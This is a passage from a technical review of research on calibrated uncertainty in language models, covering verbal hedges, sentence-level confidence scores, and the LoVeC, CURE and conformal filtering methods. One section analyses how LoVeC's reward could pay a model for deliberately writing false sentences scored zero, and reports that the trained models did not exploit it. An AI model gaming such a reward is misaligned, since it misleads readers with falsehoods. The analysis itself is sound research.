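Band and colleagues' model mostly avoids the ambiguity of words by writing percentages. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven probability expressions, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". But on average the models read "possible" as about 51%, compared with about 37% for people. They also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" somewhat higher values than people do.

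If the simulated reader takes "possible" to mean 51%, the model will learn to use the word for claims that are right about half the time. A typical person would then underestimate the chance that those claims are right by 14 percentage points. Petridis and colleagues also cite Belém and colleagues' finding that a model assigns a higher probability to the same expression when the statement agrees with the model's prior knowledge. People do this too, but much less. A simulated reader could therefore give a sensible forecast by relying on its prior knowledge, even if the wording would mislead someone who doesn't know the answer.

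The human average for "possible" hides a split, with some people reading it as close to zero and others as close to 50%. Suppose people's readings of a word have an average of m and a variance of v, and the claims it describes are right with probability p. The average Brier penalty is then

p(1 − p) + (m − p)² + v

If claims described as "possible" are right 30% of the time, and half the readers take the word to mean 10% while the other half take it to mean 50%, the average reading is right but every reader is off by 20 points. This disagreement adds 0.04 to the squared-error penalty. The word can't be calibrated for both groups, but writing "30%" would avoid most of the problem.

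In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) measured how vague confidence wording is in seven languages. GPT-5 mini wrote hedged answers, and up to ten native speakers per language gave a lower and an upper limit for how confident each answer sounded. The ranges were 22 to 29 percentage points wide on average, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers read the lowest-confidence hedges as more confident than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers read the highest-confidence ones as less confident. Some of these differences may come from unnatural phrasing, since native speakers did not check all the hedges. The true disagreement may be wider, because the researchers excluded people who read a high-confidence hedge as below 40% or a low-confidence one as above 60%.

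The effect of a hedge on calibration also depends on who interprets it. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings of 115 expressions, averaging 336 ratings each, and used them to convert the hedges of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 into confidence scores. The scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where they did worse than chance.

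VOCAL uses graded answers to learn a separate confidence value for each expression and each model. The resulting scores are competitive with those from methods that need several samples. But only a program with the learned table benefits, because a person who sees "possible" still reads it in the usual way. To help that person, the model would have to choose different words.

### LoGU and hedges without degrees

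In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoid the question of what "likely" means by training models either to state a claim plainly or to mark it as uncertain. GPT-4o splits a model's answer into claims, checks them against Wikipedia or web pages, and rewrites some of the false ones, so that "She was born on August 15, 1974" becomes "I am not sure when she was born". GPT-4o then reassembles the claims into a fluent answer, and the researchers fine-tune the model on these answers.

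Fine-tuning encourages the model to hedge but doesn't ensure that it hedges in the right places. The researchers therefore also create a bad version of each answer, in which GPT-4o hedges the true claims and leaves the false ones unchanged. They use direct preference optimisation to teach the model to prefer the good version to the original answer, and the original to the bad version.

On biographies, the share of plainly stated claims that were true rose from 38.8% to 65.4% for Mistral 7B and from 51.9% to 71.4% for Llama 3 8B. The table shows the average number of claims per answer for Mistral 7B before and after training on three datasets.

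| Dataset | True claims | False claims | Hedged claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 17.7 → 12.3 | 27.9 → 6.5 | 6.3 |
| LongFact | 28.4 → 21.8 | 4.6 → 2.1 | 5.4 |
| WildHallu | 20.8 → 18.9 | 8.3 → 3.5 | 4.5 |

On biographies, the model dropped about four false claims for every true one it lost. On LongFact, where most of its claims were already true, it lost more than two true claims for every false one it dropped. The LongFact result doesn't fit well with Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the training preserves the information in the answers. They also turned the hedged claims into short questions to test whether the model lacked the answers. It failed 81% of these questions for biographies but only 55% for LongFact, so nearly half of its LongFact hedges were on things it could have answered.

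The method helps a reader's forecasts less than linguistic calibration aims to. Someone who takes the unhedged claims in Mistral's biographies as certain will still be wrong about a third of them. "I am not sure when she was born" leaves out the model's best guess, which could have a 40% chance of being right. Yang and colleagues chose simple hedges because they consider them more natural and easier to interpret. In their human evaluation, people found answers most helpful when the target share of hedged claims was 20%, and less helpful when it was 60%.

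### Whether hedges match the model's own confidence

A model's hedge is *faithful* if it matches the model's internal confidence, which researchers usually estimate from the agreement between sampled answers. *MetaFaith* (2025) found that faithfulness and calibration can diverge. A model that repeats a common misconception in every sample and states it firmly is faithful, but it leaves the reader confident in something false.

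Models might use hedges consistently, even if humans use them differently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average internal confidence in the sentences that contained it. They then measured the gap between this average and the model's confidence when it used the same hedge in new answers. For GPT-5, the average gap was 0.11 on the same task and 0.26 on a different one.

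For Qwen3 32B, the order of the hedges had a rank correlation between tasks of only 0.27. The correlation rose to 0.88 when the absence of a hedge was counted as one of the expressions. Models' wording therefore mostly separates hedged answers from unhedged ones, and a reader who learns what a model's "probably" means on one subject can't rely on that meaning in another.

Training can make a model's hedges match its internal confidence more closely. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tunes a model on its own answers, with hedges based on how consistent its samples are. This resembles the summary step in linguistic calibration and needs no correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) found that a Llama 3.1 8B model trained this way still hedged incorrectly when its internal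 confidence was low. The paper's reinforcement-learning method kept hedges aligned with confidence at all levels. Neither method corrects a model that is consistently wrong, but Band and colleagues' reward can, because it compares the reader's forecast with the true answer.

### Questions the training does not cover

The definition of linguistic calibration depends on which questions readers will face, and nobody knows that in advance. Band and colleagues used one trivia question per paragraph and wrote the request for the paragraph from that question. The reward for the *Treasure Island* paragraph depends on whether the reader can name the book, so a false statement about why the boy hid in the barrel doesn't lower it. The evaluation on biographies tested such side claims, and the ECE was 0.27.

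In principle, the definition can cover omissions, which confidence scores for claims cannot, because a reader will forecast badly on a question about something the text left out. But this affects training only if somebody includes the question, and if the request for the text is written from that question, the text is unlikely to leave the subject out. The same applies to questions about several claims at once, such as whether everything in a paragraph is true. Calibrated forecasts for the individual claims do not settle these questions.

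Readers can also check an answer instead of relying on it. *U-Lens* (2026) describes using a long answer as a continuous process of locating the uncertain parts, evaluating them and responding. A forecast made from the text alone leaves out that response, and confidence information can make the response worse. In the experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing uncertainty for single tokens made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect its errors. Showing it for the relations within an answer made them click fewer links and run fewer web searches. Readers may treat the uncertainty display as a substitute for checking, which is risky if the display is badly calibrated.

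## Training models to score their claims as they write

A program can't easily act on hedges in running text. If the model writes a confidence score after each sentence or claim, a program can flag or delete the doubtful ones without sampling more answers for comparison. In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to score every sentence they write. CURE, introduced in *Think Through Uncertainty* (April 2026), trains the model to score individual claims and to make more of them true. The two papers disagree about whether group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which reinforces the better answers in a group, can teach a model to give such scores.

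### LoVeC's reward and preference pairs

In LoVeC, the model ends each sentence with a whole number from 0 to 10. A grader with access to web pages or Wikipedia rates the same sentence from 0 (completely incorrect) to 10 (completely correct). Dividing both by 10 gives a confidence c and a grade f. For an answer of n sentences, the GRPO version of LoVeC uses the reward

λ × (1/n) × Σ [1 + (f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c)) / R]

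where λ and R are scaling constants. If the only grades are 0 and 1, this is a rescaled logarithmic score. With grades in between, the best confidence is the average grade the model expects, so a score of 7 has the ambiguity that Huang and colleagues' distributions were meant to remove.

The other version of LoVeC uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). The original model writes an answer without scores, and GPT-4o grades each sentence. Each sentence's score is its grade in the preferred copy of the answer and a random different number in the rejected copy. If the grade is 9, the rejected score could be 8 or 0, and the pair doesn't indicate that 0 is the worse mistake. Both copies contain the same sentences, so the comparison never rewards the model for changing what it says about the subject.

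Both versions start with ordinary fine-tuning on the graded answers, which teaches the model the format. Using GPT-4o during GRPO would have been too expensive, so a frozen copy of the model did the grading instead.

### Results on fixed and new answers

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to write paragraphs about subjects from WildHallucinations, a collection of things that users had asked chatbots about. They tested the models on 792 held-out subjects, on biographies, and on PopQA, which covers people, cities, films and companies. GPT-4o graded the test answers. On a sample of 312 sentences, its grades had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the average of two human graders' scores.

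The tests used two settings. In *free-form tagging*, the model writes its own answer and scores it along the way. This is how people would use the method, but different models write different sentences, so their results aren't strictly comparable. In *iterative tagging*, every model scores the same fixed answer, one sentence at a time, and can see the scores it gave to earlier sentences.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. Each cell contains the Brier score, the ECE-M (the calibration error for graded correctness) and the rank correlation between confidence and grade, all in percent. LUQ, which compares each sentence with other sampled answers, is the main competing method.

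| Method | WildHallucinations | PopQA | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ | 14.5 / 21.5 / 56.8 | 16.7 / 23.2 / 62.5 | 20.0 / 29.5 / 63.8 |
| Untrained model | 10.8 / 6.0 / 9.1 | 21.7 / 23.7 / 4.9 | 20.9 / 24.1 / 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning only, fixed answers | 9.1 / 15.2 / 51.1 | 18.0 / 25.9 / 52.7 | 16.6 / 25.8 / 56.0 |
| GRPO, fixed answers | 5.7 / 2.5 / 57.0 | 11.3 / 6.2 / 62.8 | 8.5 / 4.2 / 64.7 |
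| DPO, fixed answers | 6.0 / 5.0 / 60.4 | 9.6 / 1.7 / 63.1 | 9.0 / 7.3 / 65.6 |
| GRPO, own answers | 6.0 / 8.2 / 63.1 | 10.1 / 5.1 / 63.0 | 10.1 / 11.1 / 68.7 |
| DPO, own answers | 6.3 / 5.4 / 62.1 | 10.3 / 4.0 / 62.6 | 9.2 / 6.1 / 67.4 |

On fixed answers, the GRPO model was far better calibrated than LUQ but ranked the sentences almost equally well. LUQ's developers had not tried to calibrate its scores, so adjusting them on the same graded training data might have removed much of the calibration gap. The stronger argument for LoVeC is that it ranks sentences about as well as LUQ in much less computing time. With Gemma 2, it needed about a twentieth of LUQ's time on the 792 test subjects, because its scores add only a few tokens to an answer that the model writes anyway.

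The untrained model's ECE-M of 6.0% on WildHallucinations is another example of good calibration from scores that carry almost no information, since its rank correlation was only 9.1%. This good calibration did not carry over to biographies, a harder subject, where its ECE-M was 24.1%, although the trained models' results mostly did carry over.

The two kinds of score also complement each other. Averaging LUQ's score with the DPO model's raised the rank correlation on biographies from 67.4% to 72.5%, but nearly tripled the ECE-M, from 6.1% to 18.0%.

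The trained models may rank sentences partly by recognising obscure subjects rather than by judging each sentence. When Zhang and colleagues hid the scores of earlier sentences, the GRPO model's rank correlation fell from 57.0% to 43.0%. They suggest that earlier scores act as an anchor and help the model concentrate on the current sentence. But the correlation could also have fallen because earlier scores indicate how well the model knows the subject, or because an input without scores is unlike the model's training data. Measuring rank correlation within each answer would help to show how much the models rely on the subject.

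One of the paper's examples contains a confident mistake. In a paragraph about *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a US Supreme Court case on scientific evidence, the DPO model gave a 5 to the false statement that all states had to adopt the court's standard. It gave an 8 to another false statement, that a panel of scientific advisers now evaluates expert evidence. The paragraph's last sentence, which the model scored 10, correctly assigns that role to the trial judge.

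The results also vary with the model and the format. With Gemma 2 on PopQA, the GRPO model's ECE-M on fixed answers was 18.1%, worse than LUQ's 15.1%. On the short questions of TriviaQA, the GRPO and DPO versions of Llama 3 had AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.71. The model from *Rewarding Doubt*, which was trained on TriviaQA itself with about thirty times as many examples, reached 0.86.

On WildHallucinations, the logarithmic reward gave an ECE-M of 2.5%, compared with 8.7% for a squared-error reward and 10.8% for one based on the absolute difference. Zhang and colleagues credit the logarithmic reward's advantage partly to its being a proper scoring rule. Squared error is also a proper scoring rule, so the logarithmic reward more likely beats it because it penalizes confident mistakes much more harshly.

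### False sentences with a score of zero

LoVeC's confidence reward has the same weakness as any pure scoring penalty applied to the whole output. A model that can tell a sentence is false and scores it 0 earns as much reward as it would for scoring a true sentence 10. It earns less for a sentence that is only probably true.

The published code adds a small bonus for correct sentences, but the bonus is too small to stop a deliberate falsehood from earning more than a sentence that is probably true. The code sets R to about 6.9, multiplies the bracketed part of the reward by 10, raises the product to the power of 1.5 and adds up to 1.5 points for correctness. A certainly true sentence then earns 33.1 points and a certainly false one earns 31.6. A sentence with a 70% chance of being true earns 28.6 on average. A sentence needs about a 95% chance of being true to earn more than a deliberate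 falsehood.

The power of 1.5 also makes the reward slightly improper. If a sentence has a 70% chance of being true, a confidence of about 0.72 earns the highest expected reward. This rarely matters, because the model can only write whole numbers.

In practice, the model did not exploit the reward. On WildHallucinations, the average grade of its sentences was 0.72 before training, 0.73 after GRPO and 0.74 after DPO. The average answer length stayed between 130 and 135 words. Zhang and colleagues also read 100 answers from each trained model and found no systematic repetition or copying of the prompt.

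A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does, and a model asked about King's College, Cambridge rarely writes a sentence it can identify as false. The training was also short and included a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The check covers only one dataset and a single pass through the training data, so it doesn't show that longer training would be safe. In Tan and colleagues' experiments with a logarithmic penalty, accuracy on short questions did collapse. The design of the DPO version avoids this risk.

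### CURE's three stages

CURE separates the reasoning from the answer. The model first writes out its reasoning, including how certain each fact is. It then lists its claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. A further prompt turns the claims above a chosen confidence into the final answer, written as fluent text with the confidences attached.

The first stage teaches the format. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B write about 3,000 such responses and used a tool called VeriScore to check the claims against web evidence. Llama 3.3 70B then corrected the confidence scores to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and close to 0 for unsupported ones. After fine-tuning on these responses, the researchers ran a round of GRPO that rewarded claims that were relevant to the question, checkable and faithful to the reasoning.

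CURE's second stage trains the model's confidence scores. The model writes four responses to each prompt, and the one with the worst Brier score becomes the rejected example for DPO. To make the preferred example, Llama 3.3 70B rewrites that response's confidence scores and the remarks that justify them, but leaves the claims unchanged. LoVeC's pairs also differ only in confidence, but their rejected scores are random numbers rather than the model's own mistakes.

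The third stage trains factual accuracy with GRPO. The reward for N claims is

Σ (z − ε)

where z is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one, and ε is 0.6. A correct claim therefore adds 0.4 and an incorrect one subtracts 0.6, so adding a claim is worthwhile if its chance of being right is above 60%. At ε = 0, a wild guess would cost nothing, and at ε = 1 even a correct claim would earn nothing. The training signal skips the confidence numbers and the remarks about confidence, so that pursuing accuracy doesn't teach the model to claim certainty.

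This masking only partly protects the confidence scores, because the same weights produce both the claims and the scores. During the third stage, the AUROC rose from 0.648 to 0.667 on FactBench, a set of prompts that tend to provoke false answers, but fell from 0.688 to 0.676 on biographies.

### Joint training against separate stages

*Think Through Uncertainty* compares the staged method with a joint reward, Σ (z + 1 − (z − p)² − ε), where z is correctness and p is the stated confidence. The joint reward combines correctness with a Brier penalty, as RLCR does for a single answer. The table gives results on FactBench. All the rows start from the same model, after the format stage.

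| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.605 |
| Joint reward, 4 responses per group | 82.2% | 0.181 | 0.608 |
| Joint reward, 16 responses per group | 83.9% | 0.154 | 0.620 |
| Joint reward, 16 responses, wrong claims weighted up | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.621 |
| Confidence only, GRPO | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.602 |
| Confidence only, preference pairs | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.648 |
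| Preference pairs, then factual accuracy | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.667 |

Joint training made the model nearly as accurate as the staged method did, but barely improved how well its confidence scores separated right claims from wrong ones. About 95% of the scores ended up above 0.9. As training made more claims correct, high scores were accurate more often, and the model gave them to nearly every claim.

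The stated confidence had little effect on the reward. At a confidence of 0.95, a right claim earns 1.40 and a wrong one earns −0.50. If 84% of the claims are right, lowering every confidence from 0.95 to 0.84 raises the average reward by only 0.012 per claim. Differences in reward between the responses in a group therefore depend almost entirely on how many claims are right.

The comparison also puts the joint method at a disadvantage, because the added 1 in its formula cancels the penalty for dubious claims. With ε = 0.6 and honest confidence, a claim with probability p of being right receives an average reward of p² + 0.4, which is positive even for a claim that is certainly false. Leaving out the 1 would have kept the penalty for miscalibration and restored the penalty for weak claims. The experiment is good evidence against this particular joint reward, but weaker evidence against joint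 training in general.

Training on the preference pairs also raised accuracy, from 78.1% to 82.5%, although both versions in a pair contain the same claims. The model may have learned to express more doubt in its reasoning and then to list fewer doubtful claims.

On biographies, CURE raised accuracy from the original model's 45.7% to 65.9%, but ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.189. The original model's confidence came from token probabilities, and the paper attributes its better calibration to uniformly low confidence on a task where it was usually wrong. But uniform scores would have an AUROC close to 0.5, and the original model's was 0.691, slightly above CURE's 0.676. The token probabilities were therefore informative, and CURE's written confidence scores did not improve on them for biographies.

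### Why GRPO worked for LoVeC

LoVeC's reward depends almost entirely on confidence. A false sentence earns −31.6 points with a score of 10 and 17.2 with a score of 9, while the bonus for a correct sentence is at most 1.5. One overconfident score can therefore decide which answer in a group gets the highest reward, whereas in CURE's joint reward the number of correct claims decides this.

This can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO also failed to improve CURE's ranking when the reward depended only on the confidence scores. The length of the answers may matter. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that standard GRPO gives every token of a response the same credit. Training therefore discourages a well-judged confidence score if the response does badly overall. LoVeC's answers are single paragraphs of about 130 words, whereas a CURE response contains reasoning and a list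 of claims (19 in one of its prompt's worked examples), so the credit for any one confidence score is noisier.

LoVeC and CURE also differ in their data. LoVeC's training and main test use the same kind of request, for a paragraph about a named subject. CURE's 4,000 training prompts are more varied, and its tests come from separate benchmarks.

The contrast also depends on the measures. LoVeC compares confidence with grades from 0 to 10, while CURE marks claims as right or wrong, so neither their Brier scores nor their ranking measures are comparable. Compared with fine-tuning alone, GRPO cut LoVeC's ECE-M on WildHallucinations from 15.2% to 2.5% but raised its rank correlation only from 51.1% to 57.0%. In CURE's confidence-only run, GRPO lowered the ECE from 0.157 to 0.136 and left the AUROC unchanged. In both cases GRPO improved the level of confidence more than the ranking, and the improvement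 was much larger in LoVeC.

Later work suggests that the range of confidences a model starts with matters. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that, in training with RLCR's reward, confidence stayed on a few high values. Eight responses to the same question contained fewer than 5.3 different confidences on average. If wrong responses almost never come with low confidence, training has almost no examples of low confidence to reinforce. The paper adds a supervised stage that widens the range before reinforcement learning. This roughly doubled the number of different confidences, lowered the Brier score and raised the AUROC without reducing accuracy. Joint training can therefore work for single answers. LoVeC's initial fine-tuning on grades from the whole scale may have had a similar effect. CURE's model also started from corrected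 confidences, but most of them fell into three narrow bands.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* reports success with GRPO on sentence scores, even though its reward combines several goals. The main goal is for each score to match how consistently the model repeats the sentence's content in other samples. The other goals are correctness, calibration and format, each with its own weight. The model also predicts how many of its scores match. If a response is above average on the main goal, the method multiplies the credit for that goal by up to two, depending on how accurate the prediction was. The paper reports improvements of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning, while maintaining accuracy and calibration. However, it is easier for a model to match its scores to its own samples than to the truth.

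### Reliability labels in the reasoning

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses labels instead of numbers. Its method, calibration-aware generation, trains a model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and then to write an answer that relies only on the reliable steps. The model can still explore uncertain ideas in its reasoning without including them in the answer.

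To build the training data, VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step against search results. A step counts as reliable if the share of its claims that are supported reaches a threshold. GPT-5 then edits the original answer to remove or soften whatever came from unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this editing raised the average factuality score from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the edited answers contained nothing beyond the original reasoning and answer. The researchers fine-tuned models on the labelled reasoning and the edited answers. They then trained the smaller models to imitate larger trained ones on text that the smaller models had written.

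The table gives averages over five benchmarks. Precision is the share of claims that are supported. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number expected for that kind of question, capped at 100%.

| Model | Precision before → after | Recall before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, with imitation | 55.1% → 65.0% | 75.0% → 73.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, with imitation | 60.2% → 69.7% | 79.4% → 76.8% |
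| Qwen3 14B | 62.7% → 72.5% | 79.9% → 78.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% → 70.4% | 67.7% → 79.0% |

The Qwen models probably left out more than their small losses in recall suggest. Qwen3 8B's final answers became 63% shorter. If the number of claims per token stayed the same, the answers lost more than half of their true claims. Recall can miss such a loss because it is capped at 100%. If a question calls for 20 claims, an answer with 20 true claims and one with 40 both score 100%. Many readers would welcome the shorter answer, but recall doesn't measure whether it kept the most important facts.

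Part of the improvement comes from the edited answers, even without labels. Luo and colleagues combine precision and recall into one score, which training raised from 67.5 to 73.1 for Qwen3 14B. Averaged over the same benchmarks, training on the edited answers alone gave 69.7, and training on the original answers with labels gave 68.0. The labels also influence what the trained model writes. The answers grew longer when Luo and colleagues changed unreliable labels to reliable ones, and shorter when they did the opposite.

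Despite the method's name, the researchers tested its confidence labels for discrimination rather than calibration. They measured how well the labels ranked correct reasoning steps above incorrect ones, and the labels did better than an untrained model acting as a judge. Each label has only two possible values, so a reader can't tell whether "reliable" means 75% or 99%.

### Leaving out doubtful claims

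Both CURE and calibration-aware generation leave out claims that the model doubts. Luo and colleagues derive the best cut-off from the value of each outcome. Suppose a true claim is worth u₁ to the reader, a false one costs u₂, and an omitted one is worth nothing. Including a claim with a probability p of being right has an expected value of

u₁p − u₂(1 − p)

which is positive when p is above u₂/(u₁ + u₂). If a false claim does twice as much harm as a true one does good, the cut-off is two thirds.

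CURE keeps claims with a confidence of at least 0.8, which is the right cut-off if a false claim is four times as harmful as a true one is useful. Its training reward, with ε = 0.6, uses a ratio of only 1.5. Changing ε requires retraining the model, but a user can move the threshold at any time, for example to get a cautious answer about a medicine and a fuller one about a film.

The rule assumes that the model's confidence is calibrated. If the model is overconfident by 0.2 near the threshold, as it may be on biographies, claims marked 0.8 are right only 60% of the time, and the filter keeps claims that the reader would rather not have. If the confidence scores also discriminate poorly between true and false claims, the filter has to remove many of both. Bouchard and colleagues' filter discarded slightly more true claims than false ones but still raised accuracy considerably.

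A developer with a set of graded answers can choose the threshold without trusting the model's probabilities. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a method for this that Mohri and Hashimoto published in 2024. For each graded answer, the developer finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. If an answer has claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and only the one at 0.8 is false, the threshold must be just above 0.8, which also removes the two true claims below it. With n graded answers and a permitted failure rate of α, the developer sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 99 answers and a failure rate of 10%, this is the 90th.

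If new questions come from the same source as the graded ones, at least 90% of the filtered answers will contain no false claims. This guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated. But an empty answer contains no false claims, so a method with poor discrimination can meet the guarantee by deleting nearly every claim.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all questions. A threshold could fail on 2% of questions about cities and 30% of questions about obscure people and still meet the 10% limit overall. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by rescaling the claim scores separately for each prompt before applying a common threshold.

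A model can often make a doubtful claim less specific instead of deleting it. One example in CURE's prompt is about the strike that preceded the 1886 Haymarket riot in Chicago. The claim that police killed two demonstrators has a confidence of 0.4, and the claim that they killed several has 0.95. A filter applied only to the claim with the exact number would remove the deaths from the account. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) cites evidence that such rewording can work better than removal in long answers. Accuracy scores alone can't show whether a model has made its claims too vague, because a vague claim counts as much as a precise one.
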